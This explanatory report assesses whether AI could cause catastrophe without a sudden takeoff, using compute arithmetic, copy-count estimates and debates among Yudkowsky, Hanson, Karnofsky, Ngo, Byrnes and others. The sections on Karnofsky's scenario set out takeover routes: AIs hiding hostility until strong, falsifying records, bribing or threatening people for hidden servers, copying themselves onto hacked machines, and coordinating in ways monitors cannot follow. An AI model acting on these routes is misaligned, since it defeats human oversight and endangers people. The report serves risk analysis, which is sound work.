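# Catastrophic AI risk without a sudden takeoff: accumulated compute and coordination

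## What a sudden takeoff is and what the claim says without it

In one familiar argument about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI), a single system improves itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, and people lose the power to stop it. Researchers call this event *foom*. Another argument is that, even without foom, many AIs, a great deal of computing power, and the firms, armies and governments that use them could together become dangerous enough to end human control over the future, or human life. No single AI has to quickly surpass the others, and the change may take years.

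The difference matters because people have often treated slow scenarios as a reason for calm. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that slow scenarios would probably change the balance of power less in the short term, and so leave more time for safety work. They also thought these scenarios were less vulnerable to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. They advised trying to make slow scenarios more likely but aiming current safety research at fast ones, because less work will get done overall if events move fast. If slow scenarios have dangers of their own, researchers who follow this advice will give those dangers too little attention.

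### Compute, models and instances

*Compute* means computing power. Engineers count it in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and developers use compute both to train it and to run it. In *training*, the developer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. *Running* the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task, and every answer requires additional FLOP. Each running copy is an *instance*. An *agent* is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A team of agents may consist of many instances of one model or of several different models.

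Unlike human workers, new instances of an AI model don't have to be raised and educated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that an operator can copy a model's accumulated memory as well as its code, and can start, stop and resume copies at will. The compute available to run the copies limits their number, and better algorithms raise that limit. *Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a company doubles its chips and also finds a way to get the same result with a third of the operations, its effective compute grows sixfold.

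### The debate over foom

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about foom in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. Yudkowsky's case rests on feedback. Natural selection built brains and brains built science, but science has not yet rewritten the brain, so the brain's basic design has stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have that limit. He compared the two situations to two ways of holding a bond. An investor who sets the interest aside collects the same amount *m* every year, so her total interest grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If she buys more bonds with the interest, her holdings grow in proportion to their size, dy/dt = m·y, and a starting stake of 1 becomes e^(m·t).

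He expected self-improvement to be even more abrupt than the second curve. Either each improvement would fail to bring on the next and the process would die out, or it would explode. He thought it would take a coincidence for diminishing returns to keep the curve gentle. Extra compute could turn a process that would have died out into one that explodes, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. He imagined an AI gaining this compute by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet.

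Fast growth alone would not put one system ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky also relied on the claim that AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, so one system's improvements would not spread to the rest. This led to the picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's system outgrows the rest of the world.

Hanson thought they disagreed more about location than speed. He also thought a sharp change was possible. Past trends suggested to him that some time in the next century, over several years, the world economy would start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he expected the growth to spread across many projects that compete, trade and share standards, with none of them vastly ahead. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer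 tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right ideas years early and a plan for self-improvement, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

One team of humans with better tools is thin evidence about a machine that edits itself, and Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Events have supported Hanson on who builds AI. The work now takes what Genewein and colleagues describe as historically unprecedented amounts of compute, funding and staff, far more than a project in a basement would have. Whether one of these large projects could still pull far ahead of the rest remains open.

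Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be forecasting a large population of specialised AIs, none better than a person at everything, that trade skills and improve together, though he warned that he might have this wrong. He thought the scenario unlikely because a machine able to do biological research, for example, would need so much general ability that it could learn many other jobs too. He then granted most of the scenario, in which no single system goes foom, and still concluded that "The humans are not out of the woods." AIs could sell improvements to one another, but nobody could install them in a human brain, so people would be like a country in which no one can invest.

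Hanson expected institutions to protect humans. In the future he thought most likely, software emulations of human brains do most of the work, and they would spare humans mainly because killing them would threaten the institutions that keep the peace among the emulations. For AI, he relied on similar property rights and on requiring developers to show they can pay for any harm their systems do. The disagreement at this point is about whether the law would keep protecting people who contribute very little, rather than about speed.

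### How slow a slow takeoff is

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the most widely used test of its speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. At 3% a year, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

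Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already transform a great deal. The world would therefore have very powerful AI some years before it had overwhelmingly powerful AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the inference that nearly the same technology would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's machinery but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to hold weaker AI back, so that economic growth would stay near 5% a year until a sudden end.

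Neither man had data that could settle the question. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but left the question open. Christiano's test is also flawed because it would count some steady progress as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but makes up so little of the economy that output barely moves until the last moment.

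A smooth rise can still be short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. That is too long to count as a foom, which usually means days to months, but it gives a legislature very little time to act.

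### What counts as superintelligence

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans across nearly all domains, but how capable it must be depends on which humans it is compared with. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, he suggested, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by a margin like the one between people and chimpanzees. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system, even if no single member is remarkable.

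Bostrom illustrated the collective kind with "MegaEarth", a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Such a population would do best on problems that people can split into parts and check separately. It might never solve a problem whose parts all depend on one another, just as a large group of hack writers would not produce a novel as good as Proust's.

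Extra minds may add less than their number suggests. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, Phil Goetz reported from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The counts fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for AI. Instances that share everything they learn might overcome a failure of organisation, but the remaining problems would be as hard for them as for anyone else.

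Bostrom argued that any of these kinds of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so a collective that began without a sudden takeoff might later produce one. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, found this odd because faster processors had not made AI qualitatively better, and the gains had come from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. His objection has some force against speed alone, but less against a collective that can do AI research, since researchers produce theories and algorithms.

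Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all of them, which is a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual mind. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence should reliably beat this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence first and give it the problem. Under this definition, a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of instances.

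AI that worked at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall short of this standard, and so would a group of AIs that could match one large corporation or one intelligence agency. Someone who thinks superintelligence by this standard is decades away has therefore said little about when AI might become dangerous.

### Three versions of the claim

"Catastrophe without foom" covers three different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

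In the simplest version of the claim, AIs no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together quickly enough. The writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky popularized this argument. The group would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough power to overcome all opposition, but no single AI in it would have to be a genius.

A second claim is that agents weaker or narrower than people become superintelligent when joined together, and that the danger then comes from the group's ability. One step toward this is "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that first appears in a network of specialised agents. Yudkowsky's doubt about narrow machines in skilled jobs applies here, but his doubt about sharing applies less than it did in 2008, because even agents built on quite different models can now communicate in plain text.

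The remaining claim is that, without any attack, firms, states and cultures replace people step by step because doing so benefits them, until human wishes no longer determine anything important. Its best-known form is "gradual disempowerment". Bostrom had allowed for something similar when he distinguished intelligence from wisdom. He noted that an organisation could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, and still neglect a risk that destroys it.

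All three need four premises, though in different forms.

| Premise | Human-level AIs win by numbers | Weaker agents become superintelligent together | Civilisation escapes human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough compute | Enough to run a population that could take on states | Enough to run many agents and the traffic between them | Enough to do most human work for less than wages |
| Ability to work together | Joint action against people, possibly in secret | Splitting hard problems and assembling good answers | Very little; markets and institutions supply the links |
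| Bad goals or bad incentives | Many instances with goals hostile to human control | Bad goals in the group, or in whoever directs it | Ordinary competition; no AI need be hostile |
| Failure of human response | People cannot detect, disconnect or defeat the AIs | People cannot follow what the group is doing | People see the problem, but none can afford to stop alone |

The last row matters more here than in the older argument. In a foom, people fail to respond because they have no time. If the process takes years, the argument needs another explanation, such as secrecy, dependence, rivalry between states or plain slowness. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky offered Covid as a reason not to count on time alone. Rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own vaccines. AI may be even harder to respond to than Covid, because the danger could be hidden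 and people could profit from ignoring it.

The rest of this report checks claims about compute, cooperation and human response against growth figures, experiments and incidents. Claims that an AI would have bad goals are harder to test this way. Wilks complained that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence's hostile values would come from, and the issue is still disputed. Where an argument assumes bad goals, this report accepts the assumption, and the conclusion holds only if the assumption is true.

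## The argument that human-level AIs could win by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity because there could be so many of them. Training an AI model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI would already have the machines to run a huge number of copies.

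Karnofsky defined a human-level AI as one that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. In his scenario, copies of the AI first run on the machines that trained it. Many do well-paid work, such as software engineering or trading, and the earnings pay for more hardware. Others look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thought the population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. People would then face something like a second planet of skilled workers trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

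He asked readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and to consider only whether they would succeed. Several of his answers to objections depend on that assumption.

### The arithmetic

The number of copies comes from one division:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the brain, to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. For an AI that arrives around 2036, he assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for each running copy. One copy running for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) uses 3.15 × 10^21 FLOP. The training compute could run about 320 million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

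He assumes that running each AI takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, but the true figure could be far higher. The table shows the effect of higher figures. The staff numbers come from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

| Cost of running one copy | Copies for a year | For comparison |
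|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP per second (Karnofsky) | 320 million | 5 billion people of working age worldwide |
| 100 times more | 3.2 million | 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer |
| 10,000 times more | 32,000 | About 10,000 staff at the leading AI companies combined |

At 100 times the cost, the AIs would outnumber any company's workforce but would have to multiply about 1,500-fold to match the world's working-age population. At 10,000 times the cost, the initial population would be too small to be a military threat by numbers alone. The argument then depends on how fast the copies can earn money, buy chips and improve the software.

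The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training compute to running compute, so the more compute human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run when it arrives. Cotra's median estimate for training was 10^35 FLOP. With her central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for running, the formula gives about 3 trillion copies, though the machines for such a training run are much further off.

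The formula also counts years of work, so the number of copies running at once could be larger. Training runs commonly last about 100 days, according to *Counting AGIs* (2024), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Machines that had done 10^30 FLOP in 100 days could run nearly 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once. A developer that kept those machines training its next model could still run about as many copies on other machines if it split its compute about evenly between training and running models, as OpenAI appears to do.

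### Counting the copies

*Counting AGIs* sets out Tom Davidson's early estimate of how many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could run at once on the machines that trained it. Training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies that the machines could perform 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. GPT-4 needed roughly 10^12 FLOP to produce one *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, so the machines could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted every ten tokens a second as one copy, which gave 300,000 copies.

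He expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation. If the next model has ten times as many parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and trains on ten times as much data, training takes a hundred times more compute, but running the model takes only ten times more. This growth depends on finding enough data. If developers enlarged the model without adding data, the compute for training and for running it would rise by the same factor, and the number of copies would stay flat.

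The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, guessed in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. It did not explain how it reached that number. MIRI gave the number little weight because it doubts that an instance will ever be much like a person or that AI must become a civilisation to be dangerous.

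Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a much higher estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that the machines used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the size of the computing clusters that companies expected to have by about 2027.

Most of the gap between these counts comes from their dates. *Counting AGIs* includes projections of the largest training run possible in each year. The results below come from putting those projections into Karnofsky's formula, with his figure for the compute needed to run each AI.

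| Year | Projected training run | Copies for a year | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 77,000 | 200,000 (MIRI) |
| 2027 | 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 million | Millions (Amodei) |
| 2036 | 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP | 820 million | Several hundred million (Karnofsky) |

The agreement is only rough, and part of it may be luck, because the counts use different units. Karnofsky's copy does about one person's work. Amodei's instances are so fast that a few million might do the work of hundreds of millions of people, at least on tasks that don't have to wait for the physical world. The word "instance" is also ambiguous. One copy of a model loaded onto a rack of chips can serve hundreds of users at once, and someone could count that as one instance or hundreds.

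Epoch AI avoided the ambiguity by counting work. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain would have given about 100,000.

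These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, and Epoch said explicitly that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees. A headcount of current models therefore measures how much of that kind of work is available, while Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs that can do nearly every kind of remote work, including planning a campaign against people who are trying to stop them.

Estimates of the number of AI workers worldwide in 2026 differ widely. The lowest, 6.8 million full-time workers, comes from a personal blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), and is slightly below Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone. One of the post's methods divided the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI services by what a full-time AI worker would cost, so that method measures how much AI work people were buying more than how much the chips could do.

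Capacity is much greater. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second for short requests and 500 million for very long ones. At 35 tokens a second per agent, the minimum Epoch assumed a user would accept, that is enough for 570 million agents with short requests or 14 million with long ones. Agents that work for hours have to keep track of a lot of material, so the number of useful workers these chips could run is closer to the lower figure.

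*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips made with expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. For the most capable models, the estimate is between 33 and 171 million agents at once on memory shipped through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, as Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Such counts go out of date quickly. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

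So an AI population close to the size of Karnofsky's could exist almost a decade before 2036. But it would belong to many owners, whereas he imagined one developer with a single model that can do everything a remote worker can.

### Expensive copies and scarce work

The most capable current models reason at length before they answer, so each answer takes a lot of compute. If the first human-level AI works this way, its developer may have enough compute to run only a small number of copies. In a footnote, Karnofsky considered the similar case of a developer running fewer copies of a bigger model, but he expected their total output to be at least that of several hundred million human-like workers. This is plausible if one copy that uses more compute does the work of many that use less, but it fails if the extra compute is needed to reach human level at all.

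Even then, the cost might not keep the AI population small for long. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a copy that cost 100 times too much to run would become affordable in under two years, and one that cost 10,000 times too much in about three and a half. Reasoning models are already cheap compared with people on the tasks they can do. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 could debug a piece of code for $1 to $10, while an engineer would charge $50 to $100 for the hour.

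A bigger difficulty is finding work for the copies. A firm that suddenly gained a million employees would need to divide its work into a million jobs, check the results and fit them together. New drugs would still need trials, and new machines would still need factories. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which looked at 30 days of data from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, alone, found that 84% of users run only one or two agents at a time. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*, reported that Cherny manages tens of thousands of agents on some days. As the tool's creator, Cherny is hardly a typical user, but his example suggests that the limit of one or two comes more from habit and organisation than from the technology.

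Seven million copies would be a small addition to the world's workforce, but if a company put them all to work on AI research, they would outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies by hundreds to one. Research might speed up by far less than that, however. In July 2026 Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Also, the more the argument relies on AIs that improve AI, the closer it comes to the self-improvement story it was meant to avoid.

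### Culture and ownership

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputed the link between intelligence and power. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what millions of other people learned and passed on, and to the banks, markets and networks that let strangers work together. A human-level mind without these things can do almost nothing, and even with them, one extra mind adds little. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, although John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted scientist, worked on it.

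This objection is strong against a scenario with one clever machine. It is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because his population of AIs is as large as a society and because Grace accepted that a set of AIs with far more total ability than humanity could probably take over. She also guessed that AIs would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. They might still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the habits and tricks people pick up by working beside one another.

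Her more damaging objection is to the part of Karnofsky's account in which the copies earn money and use it to buy more compute. An AI that writes advertisements or software normally gets no wage. Its owner keeps the income, the customer keeps the product, and any new knowledge spreads through the economy to people as well as machines. AIs also can't vote, and may have no legal right to own property or make contracts. So a company could have a hundred million AI workers that control nothing. Karnofsky would reply that owners will spend the income on more AIs anyway, because it is profitable, and will put them in charge of more and more. That explains how the AI population grows, but not how the AIs come to control the resources around them. For that, they would have to steal, deceive people or persuade someone to act for them.

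### Switching off the servers

People could cut the power to a hostile population of AIs. Most of the servers would be in a few places, and Karnofsky agreed that people could attack or shut these down if the danger became obvious. In his scenario, the AIs therefore behave well while their numbers grow. One is occasionally caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AIs because they are so profitable. He compared this to the period before a revolution, when rebels avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. Fighting then breaks out quickly, although there are warning signs beforehand.

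Meanwhile the AIs need what he called a headquarters, a place to run servers without human control. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them. They might exploit security holes in a company's servers and produce false records, so that its managers believe the machines are doing profitable work when they are doing something else. From a safe site they could earn more money, design weapons and build robots, until attacking the site looked too dangerous to humans. He called these examples speculative.

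Without bodies, the AIs would be slower, but they could still hire people or take over existing machines. Amodei points to self-driving cars and other robots that an AI could control through a computer. He thinks an AI "country" of 50 million geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. However, he assumes each AI is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, so his opinion is weaker support for Karnofsky's claim about AIs with ordinary human ability.

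Hiding a large population of AI agents would be hard with current hardware. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell chips, a million agents with very long requests would need about 240,000 chips, or roughly 7% of all those in existence at the end of 2025. With requests a fifth as long, they would still need about 20,000. Somebody would have to buy, house, power and cool that equipment, so a secret data center of this size looks much less likely than a deception inside a company that already owns the chips. Hiding will get easier as chips and software improve, and a few thousand agents would need far fewer chips.

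Keeping the number of AIs low might not solve the problem either. If people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's compute, a single AI that escaped could rent or hack other machines and copy itself onto them. Karnofsky repeated the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this unused compute as dry tinder waiting for a spark. Control over chips therefore matters even when few AIs are running.

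### Rival AIs and the balance of power

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, so they might use their own systems to stop anyone else's. The distribution of compute supports this for now. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. No single developer could therefore run a majority of the world's AIs, although the leaders' share is rising.

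Karnofsky answered that a balance between companies doesn't help if the AIs on every side prefer one another's goals to ours. In that case, the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. His argument is valid, but it assumes the disputed point that AIs with different makers and jobs would form one side.

Even AIs with bad goals might see no point in a war. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful groups usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference, and that these outcomes are far more likely than conquest. Such arrangements last when each side can hurt the other or has something to offer. Humans could do both at first, but we might lose both abilities once AIs could run the power stations and chip factories without us.

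### Would the copies act together?

If every copy comes from the same training run, they all share the same flaws. If testing missed a hidden hostility to human control, a hundred million copies would have it on the day the company released the model. Copies should also be good at predicting one another, and developers will train them to work in teams because teams are useful. Groups of people have none of these advantages in coordinating and have to find allies among strangers.

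Even identical copies of an AI can have different goals. If each copy's goal is to complete its own task, two copies working for rival firms are opponents. Amodei notes that models show different personalities in different circumstances, and he doubts that they consistently pursue a single narrow goal. Developers may also retrain some copies to specialise, which would make the copies less alike.

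Conspirators also need to trust one another. Karnofsky left the details open and suggested that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. A human investigator, or an AI working for one, could do the same and pose as a conspirator. If AIs found a way to prove their intentions to each other, for example by inspecting each other's code, people could try to use the same method to check the AIs. Methods that help AIs coordinate may therefore also help humans oversee them. The AIs would have the advantage if they understood one another in ways that no human tool could follow, or if the AIs people used as inspectors were copies of the same flawed model.

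In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared a group of AIs with a single AI that could do the same amount of high-level intellectual work. The AIs in the group would each be generally intelligent, might be copies of one original, and would cooperate because it suited them. Like Grace, Ngo thought humans owed their power to accumulated culture. He wrote that the trouble for chimpanzees was that millions of humans had learned from one another until the group was far more intelligent than any of its members, not that one human was clever enough to take over the world.

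Ngo thought the collective would probably be less goal-directed than the single AI, because its members might have conflicting goals. It might also be easier for people to understand, since its members have to communicate in a shared language, while the parts of one mind can develop private codes. He warned that this advantage disappears if developers let the members exchange data without a rate limit. One reader replied that a tight limit could also make the messages hard to understand, since the AIs would compress them until they looked like noise.

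Other features of a collective make it harder to control. It can redesign its own rules for working together, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. It is also hard to retrain, because the developer may not know which member to reward when the group succeeds or fails. An agent that starts to learn a useful new skill can also disrupt the others and lower the group's score, which teaches it to stop trying. Ngo concluded that it was unclear which kind of AI people should prefer if both had the same training.

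If Ngo is right that the AIs would have mixed goals, Karnofsky's numbers overstate the danger of a deliberate attack. The kind of takeover Karnofsky describes requires millions of copies to keep one secret purpose for months or years while doing other work, and a group with mixed goals would be bad at that. Ngo also described how the same group could become dangerous without a shared purpose. Competition among its members could push the group toward harmful behaviour, just as competition between companies makes the world less safe for chimpanzees, though no company is trying to harm them.

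## How large a dangerous system would have to be

Karnofsky's argument needs a large population of AIs. Other writers think a single machine would be enough, perhaps one that fits under a desk. They disagree about the *minimum dangerous size*, which is the least compute, or the fewest instances, with which AI could cause a catastrophe that people could not stop. If the minimum is large, only a few organisations can reach it, and others can watch them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built on satellite images and permits, already covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If a gaming computer is enough, tracking large data centers is little help.

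The minimum size also falls whenever someone finds a more efficient algorithm, so the first dangerous AI may be far larger than the smallest one people could eventually build. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing these two sizes.

### A gaming computer

Yudkowsky gives the lowest estimate. In a discussion quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human researchers might eventually do this on a home computer from 1995, though getting close could take them a hundred years or a thousand.

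Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubted the first claim because a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory, and a human-level mind probably has to store more knowledge than that. He still gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed, once people had found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it.

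Byrnes started from the brain, where he estimated that 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross synapses, the connections between neurons, every second. Counting each signal as one FLOP gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. He would then cut this by a factor of perhaps 100, because running an algorithm takes less work than simulating the hardware it evolved on. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He did not justify the exact factor.

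That estimate was for running an AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argued that training would also take little compute. He expects that large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI, will never reach superintelligence, and that a new kind of AI that learns as the brain does will replace them. He argued that training this new AI from scratch would take about one gaming GPU. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing.) He thought researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, which a small company could afford and which would be almost impossible to track.

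Byrnes estimated that training a superintelligence would take a thousandth of the compute that the biggest language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, would finish in 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. The AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could form 1.6 million such sets. He expected that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train a superintelligence once the method was known.

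Byrnes also expected almost no warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation takes them little further than what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for most of its development. He compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. He guessed that once the new AI looked relevant at all, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

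This would be a foom even if the AI never improved itself. It would also make the huge stock of chips in Karnofsky's argument unnecessary.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that a weak version of the new method would come before the full one, and that developers would combine it with language models and run it on their largest clusters. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also disagreed about the history of Go. Programs took many years to go from weak to strong human play, and he estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one.

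Greenblatt's objection is persuasive that the first dangerous system would run on a large cluster, since such clusters already exist and their owners have every reason to try a promising method on them. It is less persuasive that the minimum size will stay large. If he is right, the world gets a year or more of warning, but a dangerous system that runs on a gaming computer may still follow.

### How efficient the brain is

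The brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so the argument about size has often become an argument about how well evolution designed the brain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He thought the brain's software was also less than 1% efficient, since general intelligence evolved so recently.

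Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on GPU software and neural networks, answered that the brain is close to a practical limit, even if it is far from the limits set by physics. He meant that nobody could make it use much less energy without making it slower, larger or less reliable.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. Each operation then uses 10^-13 joules, or about 600,000 electronvolts. If the brain were a million times more efficient, each operation would have to read a memory, multiply and write the result back on less than one electronvolt. Erasing information always takes some energy, and Cannell argued that reliable hardware could not do all this with so little energy.

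In 2023 LessWrong hosted a small prize contest to check Cannell's physics, which drew over a hundred technical comments. The forum user DaemonicSigil argued the opposite case in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Another user, spxtr, gave the example of a standard coaxial cable, which would break the energy limit Cannell had proposed for sending signals. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser began as a supporter of Cannell's view but became much more sceptical. He thought the physical model was probably invalid, though he called himself a layman and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

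Energy matters little for this question. A comment on the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considered an AI that uses a thousand times as much power as a brain. That would be about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. An AI that inefficient could still cost less than most workers.

The number of operations matters much more. Byrnes and Cannell both estimate that the brain has up to 10^14 synaptic events per second. Byrnes thinks good software could do the same job with 10^14 FLOP per second or less. Cannell thinks an AI chip would need about 10^16, because it does a lot of arithmetic on connections that would be inactive in a brain. He multiplied this by 32 years of learning, or 10^9 seconds, to get 10^25 FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty, he estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

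At the low end, a thousand GPUs would finish in 12 days. Cannell wrote in a comment on his earlier post *Brain Efficiency* that about this many could train a brain-sized model if anyone knew how. At the high end, finishing in 12 days would take 100,000 GPUs. The chips that existed in late 2025 could form 16,000 clusters of 1,000 GPUs or 160 clusters of 100,000.

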